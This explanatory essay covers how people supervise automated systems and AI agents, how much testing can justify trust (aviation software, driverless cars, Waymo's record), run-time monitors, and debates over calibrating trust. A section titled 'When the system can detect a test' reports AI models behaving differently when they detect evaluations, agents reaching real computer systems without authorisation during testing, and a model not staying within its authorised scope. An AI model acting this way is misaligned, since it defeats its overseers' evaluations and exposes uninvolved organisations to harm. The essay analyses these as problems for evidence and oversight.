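Bainbridge's problem of supervision arises again with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2026, examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

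Although the experienced users seemed to be gradually giving up checking, they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with better supervision, watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This fits Moray and Inagaki's argument that checking less often can be sensible. Approving every action can also become an empty routine, like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

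We can't tell from the figures whether the experienced users supervised well. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving the more satisfied users in the experienced group. Anthropic also sells the agent and has an interest in showing that people can supervise it. Most importantly, an interruption shows that a user noticed something, but we would need a separate record of the agent's mistakes to know how many the user missed.

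## Could evidence ever justify total trust?

To decide whether people can safely stop checking a system, we would ideally look at a long record of how it behaves when nobody steps in. The longer the record without failures, the stronger the evidence that the system is reliable, but even a long record doesn't show that it never fails.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing in every hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting through *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*pn*).

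Now suppose the system has run for *n* hours without failing. We can rule out any failure rate that would have made this record very unlikely, which statisticians usually take to mean a chance below 5 percent. The highest rate *p* that we can't rule out satisfies e^(−*pn*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *pn* ≈ 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 hours without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average.

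By the same calculation, demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate them. Over a 30-year working life, that fleet could support a claim of no better than about one failure in 30 million hours. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion, because the 3 in the formula would become 4.7.

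In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They found that testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

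Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, and that trend might predict when it will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

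Another shortcut is to have three teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two versions will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century, probably see no joint failure, and believe the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

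Aircraft software may be that reliable, but testing can't establish it, so confidence in the software has to come partly from how engineers designed and examined it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### How many miles?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

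A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate accurately, or to show that they fail less often than human drivers.

| What the driving should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
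| The failure rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are especially hard to prove. Proving that a car reduced deaths by 5 percent would take 215 billion miles of driving, compared with 11 billion for a 20 percent reduction.

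These figures depend on assumptions that driverless cars don't fully meet. Failures have to be independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so if one car misreads a new kind of road sign, a thousand could misread it in the same week. The software has to stay the same, but companies update it. If a company counts miles from before an update, it is relying on its engineers' judgement that the update changed nothing important. The test miles also have to resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and a winter in Phoenix won't show how a car handles snow in Boston. The standard set by human drivers changes too. American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that only matched that rate would have compared poorly with human drivers by 2013.

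Kalra and Paddock, however, treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions. Its author and colleagues prefer to ask how far driving the car increases the confidence people already had in it.

For example, suppose engineers think a car is either sound, with 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or flawed, with 10. A sound car has a 97 percent chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and a flawed one has a 5 percent chance. If the engineers initially thought the two were equally likely, a clean record would make them 95 percent sure that the car was sound. If they initially thought the car had only a 10 percent chance of being sound, the same record would make them 68 percent sure. So a much shorter drive can be useful,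 but only to people who had good reasons for confidence before it began. The example also leaves out cars in between, such as one that causes 1 death per 100 million miles, which would have a 74 percent chance of passing the same test.

Showing that a car is bad is much easier than showing that it is safe, and doesn't take a billion miles of driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

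### Why engineers can't simply prove it

If testing takes too long, engineers might instead prove before a system goes into use that it will work. This can succeed for a lift because the designers know everything that can affect the control program, such as the position of the lift, the state of its doors and which buttons people have pressed. They can also specify exactly what they want, for instance that the doors never open between floors, and check that this holds for every possible sequence of events.

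Designers can't list every situation an autonomous system will face. *Autonomics* gives the example of a robot that parks cars. Customers might ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked car, and what it would do if someone ran after it shouting. Engineers can add each of these cases to the specification, but customers also need to know what the robot will do in cases nobody has thought of.

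Machine learning makes the problem worse. Engineers can prove that a car will brake whenever its neural network reports a pedestrian, but the proof doesn't cover pedestrians the network misses. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, call this relative verification, because the proof assumes that the learned part is correct. They also mention a report of a car's autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. An engineer would probably not anticipate that error and write a requirement to prevent it.

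But *Autonomics* argues that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, including how to prove a network correct. The specification could still be incomplete. Systems that each work correctly can also fail when they interact. Sifakis and Harel describe four driverless cars at a crossroads, each obeying the right-of-way rules and each waiting forever for the others.

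Meeting official rules does not prove that a system is safe either. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that an automated car could comply with every US federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not address automated driving.

Sifakis and Harel conclude that simulation and testing are the only feasible ways to validate a whole autonomous system. Simulation can cover far more miles than a real fleet, but a billion simulated miles of empty motorway would provide very little evidence. Testers of ordinary software can measure what share of the code their tests have run. Nobody has an equivalent measure of what share of possible traffic situations a simulator has covered, so we can't work out how many real miles the simulated miles are equivalent to.

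They doubt that engineers will become as confident in autonomous systems as they are in airliners, and suggest that we should "probably limit our ambitions for total autonomy". This is an unproven judgement, and they allow that new methods of building systems that ensure correctness during construction might change it.

### Checking while the system runs

Sifakis and Harel describe an alternative that allows for the main system failing. A complex program that nobody can prove correct, such as a neural network, drives the car. A much simpler monitor checks its commands against a few essential requirements, for example that the car can always stop before the obstacle ahead. If the monitor detects a violation, it switches control to a backup program that can do only a minimal job, such as slowing down in the same lane. The monitor returns control to the complex program once that program is working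 properly again.

The advantage is that engineers have to prove only the monitor, the switch and the backup correct. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design a system to suit it, and a small monitor can be designed that way even when a neural network can't.

The monitor has to act in time. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour on a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 67 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 117 metres. A monitor that calculates stopping distance for a dry road will therefore intervene 50 metres too late in the rain, even if its program has no mistakes.

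The monitor also needs independent information. If it and the neural network both use a camera that can't see a child behind a hedge, the monitor will approve a command that makes the vehicle hit her. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty didn't sound for a similar reason: both positions it compared came from dead reckoning.

Finally, the backup program needs a safe action to take. A taxi on a quiet street can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that the monitor was meant to prevent, and an airliner in flight can't stop. Sifakis and Harel themselves warn that this approach poses considerable technical difficulties.

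When run-time monitoring works, people can stop checking the car because a machine checks it for them. They still need evidence that the monitor can be trusted, but that evidence is easier to get for a small program with a precise job than for the whole car.

### Extending trust in stages

Some uncertainty will remain when a system first goes into use, so Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before wide release, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also want regulators to plan from the start to review the results and change the rules. Airlines extended the routes of twin-engined airliners in much the same way, as evidence about the engines accumulated. A driverless taxi company could begin on mapped streets in daylight, then add night driving, rain and new cities one at a time.

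The main benefit of such a scheme is that it limits the harm if the early judgement is wrong. Suppose a car is really ten times as deadly as a human driver. We would expect about one death in a pilot of 10 million miles, but more than 300,000 in the first year if the same car did all the driving in the United States, about 3 trillion miles a year.

A pilot of that size can't prove the cars are safe. With no deaths in 10 million miles, the 3/*n* rule allows a death rate as high as 30 per 100 million miles, which is over 27 times the human rate. Regulators would have to rely on injuries and minor crashes, which are common enough to count, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. That assumption is plausible for ordinary collisions, but less so for a rare fault that does nothing for years and then makes a car accelerate into a crowd.

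Evidence from one stage also applies only partly, and perhaps weakly, to the next, because the next stage adds something new. Sifakis and Harel argue that the steps between levels of driving automation are very unequal. They single out the step from Level 2 to Level 3 and the step from Level 4 to Level 5, in which the machine leaves the limited area that had spared it many of the hardest situations.

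The first stage often depends on a human supervisor, who may not be watching, as in the Tempe crash. A staged scheme also needs a rule for returning a system to an earlier stage. Without one, a company that gained permission for its cars to drive in the rain would keep it even if later evidence showed that they were unsafe in those conditions.

### When the system can detect a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so even a perfect sample of real tasks could give a misleading result.

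Suppose an AI agent completes 3,000 test tasks without ever exceeding its permissions. By the 3/*n* rule, testers can claim that it exceeds them in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. But if the agent recognised 2,700 of the tasks as tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and they support a limit of only one in 100. Testers can't calculate that limit unless they know how many tests the agent recognised.

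Volkswagen's emissions scandal involved a simpler version of this problem. Its cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. Engineers had written that software on purpose, so investigators could find the instructions in the code. A language model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no such instructions to find.

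Testing an agent can also be dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents under evaluation had reached real computer systems without authorisation. A staged scheme relies on containing failures in the early stages. A car that fails on a test track hits a barrier or a dummy, but these agents affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. We can't estimate how often agents do this from the incidents alone, because we would also need to count the evaluations in which nothing happened.

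In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after internal safety tests, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The tests gave the company a good reason to withhold trust. A pass would have been much weaker evidence in favour of trust, since a model that behaves better when it detects a test may do worse in use. That possibility also makes a failure especially worrying.

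Run-time monitoring may help because it covers real use. It is easiest when the limit is precise. A monitor can stop an agent from spending more than £500, but it is much harder to detect whether the agent's email will mislead a customer.

### What the driverless fleets show

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take over. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). It drove 50 million of those miles in the final three months. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take about 55 years instead of 500.

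Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could be low partly by chance, but even at a cautious statistical upper limit of about eight crashes, Waymo's rate would be more than 85 percent lower than that of human drivers.

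The comparison with human drivers is therefore a bigger source of doubt than chance. Waymo estimates the human rate from police reports, then applies a 32 percent correction to injury crashes because some go unreported. Without the correction, the 82 percent reduction would shrink to roughly three quarters, which is still large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached similar results in a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the study counted only crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because companies must report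 minor contacts that most drivers would ignore. Crashes involving injuries were 81 percent less common for Waymo than for human drivers.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. A passenger in Austin could not simply have relied on the average across cities.

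A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano works for Waymo, so the IIHS study is a useful outside check.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that these studies compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars, so the benefit may come mostly from automatic emergency braking. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles tested a similar objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general,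 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks company dashboards can work as publicity and play down unusual cases, Infobae reports. A car with a low average crash rate could still do something bizarre and dangerous once in 50 million miles, so a better average wouldn't resolve his criticism.

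The fleet has driven far enough to support strong claims about injuries, but not about deaths. It has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 275 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

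Waymo's record also doesn't justify trusting other companies' systems. Autoware.Universe is also a Level 4 system, and it crashed every few hundred miles. The IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies don't have to do.

### The cost of waiting for proof

People can also ask for too much evidence. Kalra and Paddock warn that rejecting a car that is safer than human drivers would needlessly prolong the dangers of human driving. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. If cars that were 20 percent safer had done all the driving, about 6,500 fewer people would have died. At that rate, five years of unnecessary delay would lead to about as many avoidable deaths as all the road deaths in 2013.

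The harm from delay would actually be smaller, because people take many years to replace their cars and a new system may work only in some places. But the argument against demanding perfection is still good, because a system that kills 25,000 people a year, though terrible by aviation standards, is much better than what it would replace.

This argument assumes we already know the car is safer, but that is uncertain before a release. It supports a careful trial much better than it supports selling a car everywhere based on a promising simulation. The argument also depends on what the machine replaces. Airliners with human pilots are already very safe, so an aircraft that flew itself only as safely as people drive would cause many deaths.

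Sifakis and Harel observe that the public is becoming less forgiving of failures by machines than of mistakes by people. This may be partly prejudice, but there are also reasons for it. A drunk driver endangers the people around one car, whereas a bad software update could endanger people around every car in a fleet. The people killed by driverless cars also may not be the ones who would have died without them. If driverless cars prevent the deaths of ten speeding drivers and kill one cyclist, fewer people die overall, but the cyclist was safer with human drivers.

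The evidence about injuries makes it reasonable for a passenger in Phoenix to take a Waymo and read her phone all the way, as total trust requires. But that is partly because other people still check the cars. Waymo collects crash reports and tests its updates, its staff can advise the cars remotely, insurers count claims, and regulators can demand explanations. The safety record that justifies her trust was achieved with these checks in place, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform if everybody trusted them as completely as she does.

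## Should designers aim at the right amount of trust, or at something other than trust?

A passenger who reads her phone in a Waymo in Phoenix trusts the car about as much as its record warrants. If she kept the habit the next day while driving her own Level 2 car, she would be trusting that car far too much. Most human-factors researchers think designers should help people match their trust to each machine, which they call calibrating trust. Critics reply that designers shouldn't aim at trust at all, however well calibrated.

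### Matching trust to the machine

Suppose Helen's accountancy firm buys a program that drafts tax returns, and her clerks have to decide how thoroughly to check its work. Muir gave designers advice for such cases in 1987, which *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises in four parts. First, the designer should help the clerks see how trustworthy the program is, for example by listing its past mistakes. Second, the designer should help them decide how good it has to be, since a clerk who gives up on it after one mistake may be holding it to a standard that no colleague meets. Third, the designer should help them divide the work, perhaps leaving salaries to the program and foreign income to a person. Fourth, if their trust is still badly adjusted, the designer should find out which expectation is wrong and correct it.

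Beltrão and colleagues describe the first part as "enhancing the perception of trustworthiness", which could also describe making the program look better than it is. A change in perception counts as calibration only if it makes people's view of the program more accurate.

Badly calibrated trust can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little, which *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls misuse and disuse. Clerks who use a program to draft tax returns misuse it if they file its drafts without noticing that it has missed a client's rental income, and disuse it if they redo every return by hand.

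Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rare the real problem is. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a warning light comes on for 99 percent of those drafts but also for 1 percent of the sound ones. Over 100,000 drafts, it comes on for 99 of the 100 bad ones and for 999 good ones. About ten warnings in eleven are false, so a clerk who learns to ignore the light is judging its warnings fairly accurately.

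Parasuraman and Riley say that designers and managers "abuse" automation when they automate a job without enough thought for the people who will work with the machine, whose role becomes whatever is left over. Uber's arrangement in Tempe fits this description, since its operator had to handle the emergencies that the car couldn't. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, and then adjusting the operator's trust may be the wrong remedy.

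A clerk's trust can be right on average but of little use to her. Lee and See therefore add resolution and specificity to calibration. Resolution is how precisely her trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the firm tries three programs that get 70, 85 and 99 percent of returns right, and she expects 84, 85 and 86 percent. Her expectations are almost exactly right on average, but she trusts the worst program far too much and the best one too little.

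Specificity is how closely her trust follows particular functions and times. If she trusts the program with salaries but not with foreign income, because it is good at one and bad at the other, her trust has high functional specificity. If she trusts it less in the weeks between a change in the tax rules and the program's next update, her trust has high temporal specificity.

None of this means that people should be suspicious of automation. Lee and See report an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to trust automation, then had them watch a system whose reliability never changed. The more trusting people caught 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for the less trusting. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

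### What 96 studies found

For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023), Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments on calibrating trust and kept 96. A study qualified only if researchers measured people's trust and compared it with what the system could do. Wischnewski and colleagues left out studies that only tried to raise trust, and noticed many of these in health care. Only two of the 96 papers were about medicine. So at least some researchers counted any rise in trust as a success.

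None of the 96 papers reported a field study. Researchers ran the experiments online or in laboratories, and few recruited experts, even for tasks such as screening baggage. They measured calibration in three main ways, each of which can give a misleading result.

| What researchers compared | Sign of good calibration | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Groups using better and worse systems (the most common) | People trust the better system more | People may overtrust both |
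| Changes in trust and changes in reliability | The two rise and fall together | Trust may rise or fall too far |
| People's reliance and the best possible reliance (18 papers) | People rely on the system as often as they should | People may rely on it to save effort |

The right amount of trust is easiest to define when trust is measured by behaviour. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, either by eye or by handing images to an automated aid, and earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could calculate the best number of images to hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 counted as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. This method only works when people can choose case by case, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi can only accept or refuse the whole ride.

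Wischnewski and colleagues point out that trust and capability have no common scale. Nobody can say whether a trust rating of 6 out of 7 matches a reliability of 99 percent without first deciding what a 6 ought to mean. Lee and See draw calibrated trust as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, but they give no units for either axis.

Even so, studies have found that people usually trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. In some studies, though, they trusted the unreliable systems too much and the reliable ones too little, which Lee and See call poor resolution. People also misjudge a system's reliability when it changes. Users whose system fell from perfect to 80 percent reliability gave lower estimates of its reliability than users whose system had been at 80 percent all along. Users whose system improved to 80 percent also underestimated its reliability.

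Telling people what a system can and can't do helped in several experiments. In one, it raised trust in both a capable and a less capable self-driving car, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. The timing of the information matters too. Okamura and Yamada built a system that prompted users only when they seemed to be relying on it too much or too little, and those users did better than people who saw its performance all the time.

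Explanations of how a system reached its answer had mixed results. In one study, people who could see more of a model's workings became worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to read. In another, people trusted displays of the system's uncertainty too much when those displays were unreliable. Adding an explanation gives users something else to trust, and they may trust it wrongly as well.

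Newer work doesn't yet fill the gaps. Beltrão and colleagues tried to work out what a trust score means. In one study, 711 people watched short videos about police use of facial recognition. In another, 227 people watched short videos about its use for payments. Participants filled in a nine-item questionnaire, then picked one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged descriptions whose scores didn't clearly differ, which left four bands of scores.

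They treat moderate to high trust as healthy, and complete trust as a warning that users may be overtrusting. That warning is a sensible reason to look further, but it doesn't show whether trust is calibrated, because they didn't measure how well either system worked. Complete trust in a system that never fails is not a mistake. Their participants also judged the systems from a video, without having used them.

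In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) use "justified trust" to mean trust in a robot whose abilities meet people's expectations and which gives them enough information to understand its behaviour. They want robots that can read people's intentions and reveal their own. For example, a robot arm reaching for one of two cups could swing out early towards its target, so that a person nearby can tell which cup it is. They have not tested the proposal in an experiment, and they warn that a robot's spoken explanations can be convincing but wrong.

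*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers examine trust too narrowly and should study it in more natural settings. That seems right, since there are no field studies. A clerk who works with a program for a year, with her own reputation at stake, may adjust her trust in ways that researchers can't observe in an hour in a laboratory.

### When checking pays

The clerks can also work out whether checking is worth their time without mentioning trust at all. Let *r* be the share of drafts that the program gets right, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking one draft. The program makes an error with probability 1 − *r*, the clerk catches it with probability *d*, and catching it saves *L*. On average, then, checking pays when

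(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an error costs £1,000 and a check takes £2 worth of a clerk's time.

| Reliability (*r*) | Chance of catching an error (*d*) | Average saving per check | Cost per check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 | £8 | £2 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | £0.80 | £2 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | £2 | £2 | Breaks even |

The program improves from one error in 100 drafts in the first row to one in 1,000 in the second, where the clerks would do better to file its drafts unread. If nothing else changes, total trust becomes the cheaper policy once the program makes fewer than one error in 400 drafts, even though it still makes mistakes.

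Helen needs evidence that the program is that good. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,200 drafts without an error would be enough. If she relies on clerks who miss a fifth of the errors, she needs 1,500 drafts in which they find nothing. She gets no more of this evidence once the clerks stop checking, so they should keep checking a sample in case an update makes the program worse.

The stakes matter as much as reliability. If an error could cost £100,000, checking a program that errs once in 1,000 drafts saves an average of £80 per draft. This is one reason airlines pay for checks on equipment that rarely fails.

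In the last row of the table, the inattentive clerks catch only one error in five. If they got any worse, the checks would no longer be worth £2. But a company can't justify total trust in a program by showing that its checks are poor. The program is no more trustworthy than before, and it still loses £10 a draft on average when left unchecked. Helen might do better to improve the checks, or to go back to preparing returns by hand if that costs less than £10 more.

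The experiments on complacency suggest that attention can also fall as a machine gets better. Suppose the program improves from 98 to 99 percent, and the clerks, who now see half as many errors, relax until they catch 20 percent of them instead of 80. The average loss from errors they miss then doubles, from £4 to £8 a draft, so Helen gets worse results with a better program.

Her answer can differ from draft to draft. Suppose a tenth of her clients have foreign income, and the program gets 9 percent of their returns wrong but only 0.1 percent of the others. It still gets about 99 percent of returns right overall. Checking a return with foreign income saves £72 on average, while checking any other saves 80p. The clerks should read the returns with foreign income closely and file the rest unread, which they can do only if their trust has functional specificity.

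It also depends on whose losses Helen counts. If clients bear £800 of every £1,000 error, and she counts only the £200 that falls on her firm, then checking a program that is 99 percent reliable seems to save just £1.60. She stops checking, although the check would save her firm and its clients £8 in total. Skipping a check can therefore be rational for the person responsible for it but harmful to the people who depend on it.

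### When nobody knows the right answer

This calculation works because a tax return is usually either right or wrong. In many other decisions, nobody can say what the right answer is. Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply calibration to those decisions anyway.

In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm on its way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about the distance. But she might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, and the tool's accuracy about distance has no bearing on that.

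Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small-world problem, somebody could list everything that might happen, even without knowing the odds. Such a list is impossible in a large-world problem because the facts are out of reach or keep changing. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply it to large-world problems.

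In their view, calibration depends on three assumptions that hold only in small worlds. The first is that the right answer is known, since otherwise nobody can say whether the user was right to follow the advice. We can know the length of a path, but not which path will avoid an injury. The second is that the standard for judging the advice stays the same, whereas advice can change what people want. A hiker who asked for the quickest way home may, after ten minutes with the tool, care more about staying dry. The third is that the goals and options are already settled. An experimenter who asks only whether the hiker followed the advice to go left has already ruled out turning back.

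Benk and Sokol also point out that delegating a choice is only one way to cope with uncertainty. The hiker could follow a rule, such as never crossing a ridge in a storm, or take small steps that she can reverse. Researchers who study calibration ask whether the delegate is fit for the job, but the harder question may be whether to delegate at all. Benk and Sokol would like AI tools to help people decide this and work out their goals and options.

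Some researchers have replied that calibration only needs a better mathematical form. Benk and Sokol mention a framework by Guo and colleagues that compares people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker, but they argue that it works only after someone has defined the decision problem, which is the hard part.

A defender of calibration could say that it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they give a 70 percent chance of rain. A hiking tool could estimate the chance of injury on each path, and its designers could check those estimates against years of accident records. This is a fair reply for choices that many people make in similar circumstances, but it won't help someone who asks an AI system whether to leave her husband.

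A better reply is that trust still matters at the higher levels. If the tool helps the hiker list her options, she has to decide whether to accept the list, and a list that leaves out turning back could hurt her as badly as a wrong distance. Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they accept calibration for well-defined problems. They make a good case against judging a decision by whether somebody followed correct advice, but they haven't shown that people can use an AI system to think through a hard choice without needing to know how far to believe it.

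### Does a designer need trust at all?

Matthew Bolton, a human factors engineer, argues in *Trust Is Not a Virtue* (2022) that trust is ill-defined, open to manipulation and a poor substitute for reliability and usability.

Support for the first charge is easy to find. Beltrão and colleagues describe the "propensity" to trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and credit this to Mayer, but Mayer and colleagues define trust itself that way, not propensity. A designer who reads that users have a high propensity to trust a payment system can't tell whether the users are trusting in general or were impressed by this system.

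Still, a definition of trust can be clear even if the literature as a whole is confused. Usability has a similar problem. Beltrão and colleagues note that the developers of a widely used usability questionnaire deny that usability exists in any absolute sense and define it as "appropriateness to a purpose". Engineers work on usability anyway by specifying which users and which task they mean, and researchers could do the same for trust.

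The charge of manipulation is more serious. Wischnewski and colleagues found experiments in which a good reputation or a humanlike manner raised trust, though neither makes a system work better. Other researchers had machines apologise or promise to improve after a failure. In one such study, the apologies and promises made a robot seem kinder and more honest but no more capable.

Defenders of calibration can condemn this by their own standard, because the extra trust doesn't reflect what the machine can do. Wischnewski and colleagues call such trust "unwarranted", though they leave open whether designers are ever justified in producing it. The standard is a good answer to anyone who thinks calibration permits tricks, but it is less reassuring about what happens inside a company. A team that has to raise a trust score by the end of the quarter can do it by giving the machine an apologetic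 voice, which wouldn't help a team that has to halve the number of errors.

The calculation supports Bolton's last point. It doesn't include trust, but it does include the program's reliability and, in effect, its usability, because a good screen makes a check quicker and more likely to succeed. Suppose a designer shows the source document beside each figure, so that a check costs 50p instead of £2. Checking now pays even when the program errs only once in 1,000 drafts, and no one has had to change how the clerks feel about the program.

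But the clerks can't see the program's true reliability, so they act on what they believe about it. The people whose system fell to 80 percent show that two groups can form different beliefs about equally reliable machines. A designer who worked only on the machine would miss this. Bolton's side could answer that "perceived reliability" describes such beliefs well enough. This repeats Oliver Williamson's objection to the word "trust", which the milk-plant studies didn't test.

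*Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) suggests a middle position, in which trusting emerges and engineers cannot design it in. On that view, the designer's job is to build a reliable program, make its errors easy to find and tell the clerks honestly where it fails. If the clerks still rely on the program too much or too little, asking about their trust may help explain why. Designers can then use trust to find out what has gone wrong without having to produce it. This is close to Lee and See's goal of appropriate reliance.

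### Reasons to distrust a reliable machine

Even a reliable and usable system can work against the interests of the person it makes decisions about. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health insurer that uses a system to score customers on their risk of future illness, then raises premiums or refuses cover based on the scores. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer still has reasons to distrust it. The insurer earns more if the scores are too high, she can't see how the system arrives at them, and she may think that no machine should make such a decision.

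Paaßen and colleagues call her attitude healthy distrust, meaning a justified wariness, based on both reasoning and feeling, about one use of a system in one setting. She might be right to trust the same score if her doctor used it to offer her an earlier scan.

They also use Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. People take a risk when their own decision may harm them, and face a danger when the harm would come from outside their control. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the system, while the customer faces a danger. Since she has no decision to make, it makes little sense to ask her to trust the system.

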